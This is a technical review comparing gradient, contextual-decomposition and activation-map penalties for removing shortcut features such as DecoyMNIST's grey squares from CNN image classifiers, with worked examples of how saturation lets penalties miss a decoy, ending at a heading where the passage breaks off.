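# How gradient, contextual-decomposition and activation-map penalties compare at removing shortcuts from image classifiers

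## The task, the shared training loss and the studies compared

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Nowadays it is almost always a neural network, which can reach high accuracy through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. One family of remedies adds an explanation penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. An explanation here is a map or score for how much each part of the picture counts towards the network's output. The penalty grows when the explanation puts weight on a part that a person has marked as irrelevant. Different penalties compute the explanation from gradients with respect to the pixels, from a technique called contextual decomposition, or from the activation maps inside the network.

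Researchers most often test these penalties on DecoyMNIST, which adds grey squares to images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image is 28×28 pixels and has a 4×4 square in a randomly chosen corner. The square's brightness is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 0 has a white square (255), every 3 a grey one (180) and every 9 a nearly black one (30). The test images also have squares, but their shades are random. A shortcut that experimenters add deliberately, like this one, is called a decoy.

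Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built the DecoyMNIST dataset in *Right for the Right Reasons* and began this line of work with a penalty on input gradients, now known as RRR. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, called RRR the seminal approach and still used DecoyMNIST as a benchmark.

A network can predict the training labels correctly from either the shape of the digit or the shade of the square. The ordinary loss depends only on how much probability the network gives to the correct label, so it does not favour the shape. If anything, it favours the shade, because the strokes vary from writer to writer but every 3 in the training set has a square of brightness 180, even a badly written 3 that looks like an 8.

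Accuracy on new images with the same coding would not show whether a network relies on the square or the digit, because both rules work there. If the shades are randomised, a network that used only the square would be right about one time in ten, which is chance for ten digits, while a network that used only the digit would lose no accuracy. Networks usually score somewhere in between. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, because the shade rule is not very simple and the shapes of digits are not very complex.

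Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, turn the idea into a definition. Let X* be a clean image with label y, and let SC be the operation that adds the shortcut belonging to a given label. A classifier f does not rely on the shortcut if

$$f(SC(X^*, y)) = f(SC(X^*, \text{permute}(y))),$$

that is, if its output stays the same when the image carries the shortcut of some other label. Accuracy on an altered test set is a looser check than this, since it counts right answers and does not ask whether each single output stayed put.

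### The loss and the penalty weight

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, wrote the training objective in a general form that covers nearly all the methods, and Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, took it over for their comparison:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}(f_\theta(X), y) \; + \; \lambda \, L_{\text{exp}}(\text{expl}_\theta(X), M)$$

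θ stands for the network's weights, X for the images and y for their labels. The prediction loss L_pred is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. L_exp measures how far the explanation, expl_θ(X), differs from the human annotation, M. The penalty weight, lambda, sets how much that difference counts. Setting lambda to zero gives the unpenalised model, called "vanilla" in the papers. Ross and colleagues also included a third term, weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small.

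A training step under a pixel-level penalty works roughly as follows for the 3 with its square of brightness 180. The network computes its class probabilities, and the training program calculates the prediction loss from the probability of "3". The program then computes the explanation, which is a score for each of the 784 pixels, and keeps only the scores of the 16 pixels in the square. It adds up their squares or absolute values, multiplies the sum by lambda and adds the result to the prediction loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the total. The total can therefore be high even when the answer is confident and correct, if the scores inside the square are large. The explanation has to be differentiable with respect to the weights so that the program can calculate how to change them to reduce the penalty.

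All of this assumes that the explanation is truthful, as Rieger and colleagues state. The penalty reduces the network's use of the square only to the extent that the explanation reflects that use. If a network can lower the scores while still using the shade, the loss will fall even though the shortcut remains.

The size of lambda means little by itself, because raw explanation terms differ enormously in scale. On DecoyMNIST, Friedrich and colleagues used 10 for RRR and 1,000,000 for CDEP, the contextual-decomposition penalty introduced by Rieger and colleagues. Values also differ between papers for the same penalty. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000 for RRR, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.001 on digits with the same squares, according to the extended version of *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023). Part of the gap probably comes from conventions,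 such as whether the code differentiates the network's output or its logarithm. Good values differ between networks too. For RRR on chest X-rays, the same extended version lists 0.001 for two networks and 0.0000001 for another.

Ross and colleagues advise raising lambda until the two terms of the loss have about the same magnitude. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten did little harm. If lambda is far too large, the prediction loss has almost no effect on training, and the network's predictions become no better than guesses.

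### Masks, and whether to penalise or reward

The annotation M is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones laid over the image. In RRR and most of its successors, a one marks a pixel that the network should ignore. Each image has its own mask. DecoyMNIST requires this because the square appears in different corners in different images. Ross and colleagues also argue that a single list of irrelevant features for the whole dataset would make little sense with a nonlinear classifier, because many features matter only in the context of particular examples.

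As Zhang and colleagues point out, the network still receives the whole picture, including the square, and the mask only determines where the penalty applies. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to painting over the square because people draw masks imprecisely, and deletion would make those errors permanent.

An image whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the RRR penalty, so annotators can skip part of the dataset. With a mask of all ones, the penalty discourages large gradients everywhere, which Ross and colleagues note can improve generalisation on its own. A gain in accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that the annotations helped, since the penalty may improve accuracy regardless of which regions a person marked.

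The loss can instead reward weight on the right region. HINT, one of the methods Friedrich and colleagues compare, uses a mask whose ones mark the digit's pixels, and its loss is the squared difference between explanation and mask. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding relevant pixels but decided against it, because even for those pixels the input gradient should be small when the input is far from the network's decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. Friedrich and colleagues add that people usually find it easier to name a wrong reason than the right one, and that a network can put weight on both the digit and the square. Penalties also have a weakness, since a network that stops using one shortcut may start using another that nobody has marked.

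### The three comparison studies

Most of the head-to-head evidence comes from three papers. Rieger and colleagues presented CDEP at the ICML conference in 2020 and compared it with RRR and with expected gradients, an attribution that averages gradients along paths from reference images to the input. Friedrich and colleagues compared six existing methods in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The six were RRR, CDEP, HINT, RRR-G, RBR and CE. RRR-G applies the RRR penalty to a coarse heat map called Grad-CAM, and RBR uses influence functions. CE, short for counterexamples, adds copies of the training images in which random values replace the marked pixels, instead of adding a penalty. Zhang and colleagues introduced TAP, a penalty on activations, at the AAAI conference in 2024 and compared it with RRR and RBR.

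| Study | Methods | Image datasets | Networks | Runs | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | CDEP, RRR, expected gradients | DecoyMNIST, ColorMNIST, ISIC skin lesions | small CNN; VGG-16 | 30 on the digit sets, 3 on ISIC | Titan X (time and memory test) |
| Friedrich and colleagues | RRR, RRR-G, RBR, CDEP, HINT, CE | DecoyMNIST, DecoyFMNIST, ISIC 2019 skin lesions | small CNN; VGG-16 | 5 | Tesla T4 (timing test) |
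| Zhang and colleagues | TAP, RRR, RBR | MNIST with decoy squares, chest X-rays, knee X-rays | small CNN; VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 | 5 | RTX 3080, 10 GB |

ColorMNIST gives each digit class its own colour. DecoyFMNIST adds the grey squares to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The ISIC images are photographs of skin lesions, and the shortcut is the coloured patches that already appeared beside some lesions in the original data. Zhang and colleagues added the shortcut to the X-rays themselves, using short strings of letters that imitate the tags on hospital radiographs, with "ABC" on normal chests and "XYZ" on those with pneumonia.

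The networks are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image and pass the resulting maps from layer to layer. For the digit and clothing images, all three groups used small CNNs with two convolutional layers. Rieger and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues used nearly the same network, with 20 filters of 5×5 pixels in the first layer and 50 in the second, while Zhang and colleagues used 100 filters of 3×3 pixels in each layer. For the medical images, they used larger, standard designs. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 layers, ResNet-18 has 18 layers with connections that skip over some of them, and DenseNet-121 has 121 layers, each taking in the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

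These networks are small and old by 2026 standards, and none of the three groups tried the penalties on a vision transformer, the other main design for image models. In a newer study, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on clothing images with three kinds of planted shortcut (a coloured patch, a telltale background and a colour cast over the whole picture), each at several strengths. Their penalties work on input gradients, so the study is better evidence on how gradient penalties compare with other uses of a mask than on how they compare with CDEP.

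### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Methods being compared should receive masks that carry the same information. In the study by Friedrich and colleagues, the penalty methods receive the outline of the square and HINT receives the pixels of the digit, so a difference between HINT and RRR may reflect the annotation as well as the explanation. The comparison between RRR and RRR-G is cleaner because both receive the same mask.

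The network and its training settings should match too, including the starting weights, the layers trained, the batch size and the weight decay. Ghitu and colleagues, citing earlier work, argue that RRR needs strong weight decay to do well, so a comparison with little weight decay could put it at a disadvantage. Memory limits can also make a comparison uneven. On the skin lesions, Rieger and colleagues had to run RRR with batches of 16 images and a low learning rate, and they report that they could not search its settings more widely.

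Tuning is the hardest part to equalise. The obvious procedure, choosing the lambda that gives the best accuracy on held-out validation images, fails when those images contain the same shortcut. Accuracy there rewards a network for using the square and so pulls lambda towards zero, as Ross and colleagues warned. The later groups dealt with this in different ways:

- Rieger and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 10,000 and, for DecoyMNIST, chose lambda on validation data.
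- Friedrich and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and took the value with the highest test accuracy.
- Zhang and colleagues chose lambda on validation images with permuted shortcuts and kept the test images apart. They gave RBR a higher range of values than RRR and TAP because its raw loss is much smaller.

Choosing lambda on the test set inflates every method's results somewhat, probably most for methods whose accuracy varies most with lambda. Dembinsky and colleagues also choose it on their shortcut-randomised test images. Zhang and colleagues' procedure is the soundest of these, but it too needs images in which the shortcut no longer matches the label, which a real dataset may not contain. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own search. Their lambda for CDEP is also the highest they tried, so a larger one might have done better, and it is a hundred times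 the highest value that Rieger and colleagues tested.

Scores can be compared directly only if they come from the same test set and use the same measure. Zhang and colleagues randomised the shortcut for the digits and knee X-rays, but for the chest X-rays, which have only two classes, they swapped it so that the tag always pointed to the wrong answer. This is a harsher test, because a network that relied on the tag alone would score zero rather than chance. The patches in the skin-lesion images are harder to reassign. Friedrich and colleagues left images with patches out of their main test set, while Rieger and colleagues scored their networks both with and without such images. The measures also differ, since accuracy, F1 score and mean error in disease grade do not share a scale.

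For these reasons, a ranking within one study is more useful than a figure taken from another paper. *Learning to Look* (2025) seems to include such figures. It lists its own DecoyMNIST result, from five seeds, beside results for CDEP and RRR that match those of Rieger and colleagues to the decimal, but its unpenalised baseline differs from theirs. Rieger and colleagues averaged over thirty runs.

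Who ran each comparison also matters. Rieger and colleagues were testing their own method, CDEP, and Zhang and colleagues were testing theirs, TAP. The study by Friedrich and colleagues looks more neutral, although several of its authors had helped devise RRR-G, RBR and CE. People know best how to tune what they built, so even without bad faith, a rival method run on default settings, or on whatever batch size fits in memory, may look worse than it is.

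## Penalties on gradients

The input gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes as a given pixel gets brighter. RRR penalises this rate at the pixels under the mask. Expected gradients average the rate over many altered versions of the image, and RBR multiplies the rate by a second derivative.

### The RRR penalty step by step

Take a network with K classes and write ŷ_k for the probability that it gives to class k. A penalty could start from the derivatives of these probabilities with respect to pixel d, added up over the classes. That sum is useless, because the probabilities always add to one:

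$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial \hat y_k}{\partial x_d} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat y_k = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\, 1 = 0$$

If a brighter pixel raises the probability of "3", it lowers the other probabilities by the same total, so the changes sum to zero however heavily the network relies on the pixel. Taking logarithms before summing prevents this cancellation because it divides each change by the probability. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 then counts for far more than a fall from 0.90 to 0.89.

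RRR takes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities, written g_nd for pixel d of image n. It multiplies this by the mask, squares the product so that rises and falls both count, and adds up the results over all images and pixels:

$$g_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log \hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}, \qquad L_{\text{RRR}} = \sum_{n,d} \left( M_{nd}\, g_{nd} \right)^2$$

Ross and colleagues chose this form by experiment. Log-probabilities worked best, and summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the most probable class. They suggest that using only the top class may be less stable because that class changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

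The logarithm in the RRR penalty keeps the penalty large on images that the network classifies confidently, and a network with a good shortcut usually classifies images confidently. With two classes, the network computes a single score z, called a logit, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the first class. The derivative inside the RRR penalty is then (1 − 2p) times the derivative of z. If z rises at a rate of 1 as a decoy pixel brightens, and p is 0.95, the RRR derivative is −0.9, or 0.81 when squared, while the derivative of p itself is 0.0475, or about 0.002 when squared. At p = 0.5, however, 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty vanishes on the decision boundary even if the network relies on the decoy pixel. With more classes, the penalty vanishes when all the probabilities are equal, which is nearly the case at the start of training.

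Other papers do not always use the same formula. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) uses the gradient of the prediction loss in the RRR penalty. If the first class is the correct one in the example above, that gradient is −0.05 and its square is 0.0025, more than 300 times smaller than 0.81. This is another reason a good lambda in one paper may be a poor choice in another.

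Lowering the penalty means differentiating a gradient, which takes extra time.

Ross and colleagues first tried the method on images of 5×5 coloured pixels, in which either of two rules was enough to determine the class. The four corner pixels had the same colour in one class only, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row had three different colours in that class only. Unpenalised networks always learned the corner rule, while networks penalised with masks over the corners learned the top-row rule. Over a wide range of lambdas and numbers of masks, the network used a mixture of both rules. Switching completely to the top-row rule took about 1,000 masked images, 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch contained some of them.

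The penalty also works without an annotator. In "find-another-explanation", Ross and colleagues train an unpenalised network, mark the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, train a second network with the penalty applied to those pixels, and then repeat the process. On DecoyMNIST, the second network was already as accurate as one trained on ordinary MNIST, but by the last round the networks had in some cases started to use the squares again. A person still has to judge which network has learned the right rule.

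### Saturation: a worked example

A gradient describes only what happens when a pixel changes slightly. Consider a two-class network with two inputs, a digit pixel d and a decoy pixel s, and the logit

$$z = d + 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The decoy therefore adds s to the logit as s rises from 0 to 1, and exactly 1 from there on. This levelling off is called saturation. (The pixel values are in standardised units, so they can be negative or greater than 1.)

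Take an image with d = 1 and s = 2. Its logit is 2 and its probability for the first class is 0.88. Making the decoy pixel slightly brighter or darker would not change the logit, so the gradient in s is zero and so is the RRR penalty. But with s = 0 the logit would be 1 and the probability 0.73, so the decoy raises the logit by 1 without any penalty. In an image with d = −0.5, the same decoy changes the predicted class, because the logit is 0.5 with the decoy and −0.5 without it.

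Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can vanish and that other methods are better at showing which pixels matter, but they argue that input gradients are exactly what one needs to constrain the boundary. In this example, the boundary lies at d = −1 when s = 2 and at d = 0 when s = 0. Close to s = 2, the boundary does not depend on s, so a penalty on the gradient there cannot detect that the boundary has moved.

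The missing 1 reappears if one averages the gradient along the way from a baseline without the decoy. Let α run from 0 to 1, so that s = 2α runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying its average by the distance travelled gives

$$(2 - 0) \times \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial s}\right|_{s = 2\alpha} d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

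The attributions that integrated gradients assigns to all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and plain input gradients do not have it.

### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients require a choice of baseline. People often use a completely black image, but then a pixel that is black in the picture gets an attribution of zero even if its blackness matters, because its distance from the baseline is zero. Erion and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging over reference images x′ drawn from the training data D:

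$$\text{EG}_d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_d - x'_d)\, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_d} \right]$$

Here f is the network's output, and U(0,1) means that every α between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The attributions add up to the output for the image minus the average output for the references.

Calculating integrated gradients accurately takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per image, which is too many to repeat at every training step. Erion and colleagues instead draw one reference and one α for each image at each step. Each estimate is very noisy, but they found it sufficient because the noise averages out over many steps. The references can come from the same training batch, which avoids loading extra images.

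In the worked example, suppose that half of the references have s = 0 and half have s = 2. For the image with s = 2, the attribution of the decoy is 1 against a reference of the first kind and 0 against one of the second, so its expected gradient is 0.5. A single draw gives 2 with a probability of one quarter and 0 otherwise. If the penalty squares each draw, its average is 1, whereas the square of the expected gradient is 0.25. The average penalty falls to zero only if the gradient is zero practically everywhere along the paths, which is stricter than requiring the expected gradient to be zero. The extra strictness is probably useful for removing a shortcut.

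The points along the paths are blends of two pictures. On DecoyMNIST, a typical blend would show a faint 3 on top of a faint 7, with pale squares in two corners. The network never has to classify such pictures, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it classifies real ones.

Erion and colleagues used their method for preferences such as similar attributions for neighbouring pixels, and did not test it with masks over shortcuts. Rieger and colleagues adapted it to masks for their comparison. The original paper does give reasons to prefer expected gradients to input gradients. Expected gradients came first on 17 of 18 benchmarks of attribution quality with synthetic data, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients and usually far ahead of input gradients. The researchers also trained models to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, and penalised differences between the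 attributions of related genes. This improved the predictions significantly with expected gradients, but not with input gradients.

Erion and colleagues also argue that their method is more flexible than CDEP. It works on any model with gradients, and the penalty can be any differentiable function of the attributions. Contextual decomposition divides each layer's output between the marked pixels and the rest, using a different rule for each type of layer, so a network with a new type of layer needs a new rule. This matters little for the plain CNNs in the comparison studies, but more for newer designs.

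### RBR and the influence term

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, extend RRR with influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples changed. For a training image x and a test image x_test, their starting point is

$$I(x, x_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}})^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

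where L is the prediction loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights tells the training program how to adjust them, and the last factor measures how this gradient changes when a pixel of x changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its inverse converts the changed gradient into a shift in the fitted weights. The first factor converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test image.

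RBR uses only part of this. Shao and colleagues drop the first factor because the test set is not available during training. They also replace the inverse of H with the identity matrix, in effect leaving it out, and sum what remains over the weights to get one number per pixel. The penalty multiplies this number by g_nd, the input gradient from the RRR penalty:

$$L_{\text{RBR}} = \sum_{n,d} \left( M_{nd}\, g_{nd} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_{nd}\, \partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

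A pixel now adds a lot to the penalty only if it affects both the current output and the direction in which training would move the weights. In two-dimensional illustrations, Shao and colleagues show that the product is sharper around decision boundaries than the input gradient alone. On DecoyMNIST, RBR needed fewer passes through the data than RRR to correct a small network.

RBR does not solve the saturation problem. At s = 2 in the worked example, the input gradient is zero, so the product is zero too. It follows from the influence term's formula that the term shrinks to zero with the loss gradient as the predicted probabilities approach the correct label. The penalty therefore also fades on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, including those it gets right because of the decoy.

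This probably explains why RBR tends to need such large lambdas on image data. For a task with photographs, Shao and colleagues used a lambda of 10,000,000 for RBR and 1 for RRR. Large lambdas also cause problems. Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the RBR penalty at a fixed value to keep the gradients from exploding, and RBR was among the methods whose training occasionally collapsed into random guessing.

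The mask in RBR can also contain −1, which Shao and colleagues say steers the network towards a pixel. Their printed formula instead penalises a −1 exactly like a 1, because squaring removes the minus sign. Their code may treat −1 differently.

In the photographs, the task was to tell horses from dogs, and the shortcut was a source tag in the corner of some pictures. Shao and colleagues tested each network on two altered versions of the test set, one with random pixel values in the tag region and one with random pixel values everywhere else. They ran the same test on pictures of plant leaves, some of them diseased, where the shortcut was the background.

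| Accuracy | Unpenalised | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, tag region randomised | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs, everything else randomised | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, background randomised | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, leaf tissue randomised | 70% | 54% | 51% |

RBR did better than RRR in both tests on the leaves, but its results on the photographs were less favourable. When little but the tag region is left intact, a network that ignored the tag should score close to 50%. The RBR network scored 76%, slightly more than the unpenalised one. Shao and colleagues count this result as a success because the RBR network scored higher without the tag (84%). But the gap between the two scores was twice as large for RRR, which suggests that RRR reduced the use of the tag more. Shao and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

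### Does a local penalty control the whole function?

RRR and RBR evaluate gradients only at the training images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) argues that this constrains the network only near those images unless something also forces it to be smooth.

They prove a version of this claim for a simple regression problem with two inputs, of which the second, x₂, is the shortcut. Their model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each input has a length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially, so long length scales mean smooth functions. Heo and colleagues assume that the penalty has worked perfectly and the derivative with respect to x₂ is exactly zero at every training point. They then change x₂ by an amount δ and derive a lower bound for the resulting change in the function:

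$$f(x + [0, \delta]) - f(x) \;\ge\; 2\,\delta\, r\; \Theta\!\left(x_1^2 x_2^6 + \delta\, x_1^2 x_2^5\right)$$

Θ means that the expression in brackets holds up to constant factors, and r is the average of one over the squared length scale. For a given change in the shortcut, the bound is small only if r is small, which requires very smooth functions. Smoothing only the shortcut direction would avoid the side effects, but Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks have no separate setting for each direction. In practice one can only smooth the whole network, for example with weight decay, which can make it worse at the real task.

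The theorem is about Gaussian processes with two inputs, so applying it to image classifiers is an extrapolation. As a check, Heo and colleagues trained a small neural network on two-dimensional points with a gradient penalty. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was independent of the shortcut at each training point but curved in between. With strong weight decay, it became straight. This is probably also why Ghitu and colleagues advise combining RRR with strong weight decay.

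The worked example allows a more concrete test. Suppose that all training images of the first class have s = 2 and all those of the second class have s = 0. RRR does not miss the shortcut entirely, because the gradient in s is 1 at s = 0. For a second-class image with d = −1, the penalty is about 0.21 before multiplication by lambda. Training can remove it by making the decoy's contribution constant, as intended. It can also move the slope to the gap between the two training values:

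| Decoy's contribution to the logit | Gradient at s = 0 | Gradient at s = 2 | Path-averaged attribution, s = 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − s), the original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(s − 0.5) − ReLU(s − 1.5), slope moved | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, shortcut removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the slope moved, the RRR penalty is zero on every training image, but the decoy still raises the logit by 1. The prediction loss is also lower with this solution. For a first-class image with d = 1, it is 0.13 if the decoy still contributes and 0.31 if it does not. Heo and colleagues' argument therefore holds here, and both RRR and RBR fail. A penalty on expected gradients would still work, because the paths between images with s = 0 and s = 2 cross the gap. It would not constrain values that lie on no path between training images, such as s = 3.

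Smoothness also closes the gap. If the second derivative of the decoy's contribution never exceeds c in magnitude, the contribution can rise by at most c between s = 0 and s = 2, because its gradient starts at zero, reaches at most c halfway, and must return to zero. With c = 0.1, the decoy could add at most 0.1 to the logit. However, the same limit would apply to the digit pixel, where the network may need to respond sharply.

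In general, the rise that can go unpenalised grows with the square of the gap between neighbouring training values. Neighbouring shades in DecoyMNIST are only 25 brightness levels apart, while a white mark that is either present or absent on a black background leaves a gap of 255. For the same smoothness, the possible rise between neighbouring shades is about a hundred times smaller. DecoyMNIST is therefore probably an easier test for gradient penalties than many shortcuts in real photographs, which are either present or absent.

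Heo and colleagues propose altering the masked pixels during training and requiring correct answers on the altered images. They prove an upper bound on how much the function can change with the shortcut. The bound shrinks as the alterations cover more of the shortcut's possible values, even without extra smoothing. But the alterations have to be large enough. In the example with the moved slope, changing s by up to 0.4 would have no effect on the logit, because the function is flat within 0.4 of both training values.

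Covering all possibilities also becomes harder as the masked region grows. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has D irrelevant inputs, each equal to the label, and one relevant input, equal to the label plus noise with variance 1/K (K here is not the number of classes). After training with random alterations, the relevant input has a weight of K/(K + D), and the irrelevant inputs have a combined weight of D/(K + D). With K = 10 and the 16 pixels of a DecoyMNIST square, the irrelevant inputs would still have 62% of the total weight. Heo and colleagues therefore recommend combining the alterations with a gradient penalty, especially when the masks cover many pixels.

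## Penalties on contextual decomposition and activation maps

CDEP, RRR-G, HINT and TAP work with activations, the numbers a network computes between the image and the answer. A saturated decoy may still produce large activations, so these penalties can catch some shortcuts that RRR misses, though they miss others.

### Contextual decomposition layer by layer

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition to score how much whole phrases contribute to the predictions of LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to CNNs, which made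 CDEP possible for images.

The user marks a group of pixels, such as the 16 pixels of a decoy. Contextual decomposition splits every activation into the sum of two parts, β, which comes from the marked pixels, and γ, which is everything else. In the input image, β contains the marked pixels and γ contains the others. Each type of layer has its own rule for passing the two parts on.

A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a bias b, a constant that does not depend on the image. The method applies the weights to each part separately and divides the bias in proportion to the size of the results:

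$$u = W\beta_{i-1}, \quad v = W\gamma_{i-1}, \quad r = \frac{|u|}{|u| + |v|}, \qquad \beta_i = u + r\,b, \quad \gamma_i = v + (1 - r)\,b$$

Here i is the layer index, and r is the share of the bias that goes to the marked pixels. If u is 3, v is 1 and the bias is 2, then r is 3/4, so β is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and γ is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

For a ReLU, the new β is what the marked part would produce alone, and γ is the remainder:

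$$\beta_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

Suppose β is −1 and γ is 3. The ReLU outputs 2, and the rule gives β = 0 and γ = 2. The marked pixels lowered the output from 3 to 2, but β no longer reflects this decrease.

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window. Contextual decomposition finds the position with the largest total, β + γ, and keeps both parts from that position. For example, if one position has β = 1 and γ = 2 and another has β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the method keeps the first because its total is 3 and the other's is 2.5, even though the second has the larger β.

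After the last layer, β and γ add up to the logit of each class, and β is the score of the marked group.

### A decoy with a score of zero

Applied to the saturation example, z = d + 1 − ReLU(1 − s), these rules give the following for d = 1 and s = 2, with the decoy pixel s as the marked group:

| Step | β (decoy) | γ (rest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted input to the hidden unit, −s | −2 | 0 | −2 |
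| After adding the unit's bias of 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit before its own bias | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The decoy raises the logit by switching off a hidden unit that would otherwise subtract 1. Without the decoy, the logit would be only 1. Contextual decomposition still gives the decoy a score of 0, and so does not detect it, because a unit that is off passes nothing on and the later rules have nothing to attribute to the decoy.

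At s = 0.5 the unit is partly on. The decoy raises the logit by 0.5, but its score is −0.17, which has the wrong sign. The sign is wrong because the bias rule assigns the unit's whole bias to the decoy, making the decoy appear responsible for the 0.5 that the unit still subtracts from the logit.

The older rule of Murdoch and colleagues would have given the right answer. When an activation function takes a sum as its input, their rule adds the terms one at a time and records how much each changes the function's value. It then averages these changes over all orders that start with the bias. In the hidden unit here, the bias raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, and the decoy returns it to 0. The decoy therefore contributes −1 to the unit and +1 to the logit. Singh and colleagues began with an extension of this rule, but it performed poorly on deep CNNs trained on ImageNet, so they changed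 how the method treats biases and ReLUs.

The score also depends on how the network builds the function. For s ≥ 0, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s), but at s = 2 the two units in the first expression have β values of 2 and 1, which gives it a score of 1. Input gradients depend only on the function, so they do not have this problem. However, contextual decomposition also gives a score of 1 to ReLU(s − 0.5) − ReLU(s − 1.5), the version with its slope moved into the gap between the training values. CDEP would therefore penalize that version, whereas RRR does not penalize it at any training image.

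Only experiments can show how often real networks use a decoy by switching units off. In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) use the term descriptive accuracy for how well an interpretation captures what a model has learned. The direct evidence on the descriptive accuracy of contextual decomposition is mixed. In sentiment analysis, Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores from several methods with the coefficients of a simple logistic regression. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition, within the range of the alternatives. These experiments used text and the older decomposition rules.

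For images, Singh and colleagues showed explanations to eleven graduate students and asked which of two networks was more accurate. With ImageNet networks, the students did better than chance only when they saw a hierarchy of pixel groups built from the scores, not when they saw the plain scores that CDEP penalises. The test was too small to be conclusive, and it measured whether explanations help people choose a network, not how well the scores measure a decoy's effect. The scores did show that a VGG network recognised a hockey puck partly by the player's skates, which is a natural shortcut.

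### The CDEP loss

CDEP compares the score of each marked group with a target supplied by the user:

$$L_{\text{CDEP}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{S} \left\| \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \right\|_1$$

Here S is a group of pixels in image i, t is the target, which is zero for a shortcut, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values over the classes. A person can mark several groups in one image and can give a group a nonzero target.

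Rieger and colleagues apply a softmax before the comparison. This function turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. If they took it over the classes, the penalty for a shortcut would always be 1, because the distance between such a list and zero never changes. It makes more sense as a softmax over the pair β and γ for each class:

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\gamma}}$$

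On this reading, training can lower the penalty without reducing the decoy's contribution to the logit. If β stays at 1 and γ rises from 1 to 4, for example, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The penalty also keeps falling as β drops below zero, so minimizing it does not drive the contribution to exactly zero.

One contextual decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass. CDEP's loss contains no gradient, so training with CDEP, unlike RRR, requires only first derivatives.

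### Penalising colour but not shape

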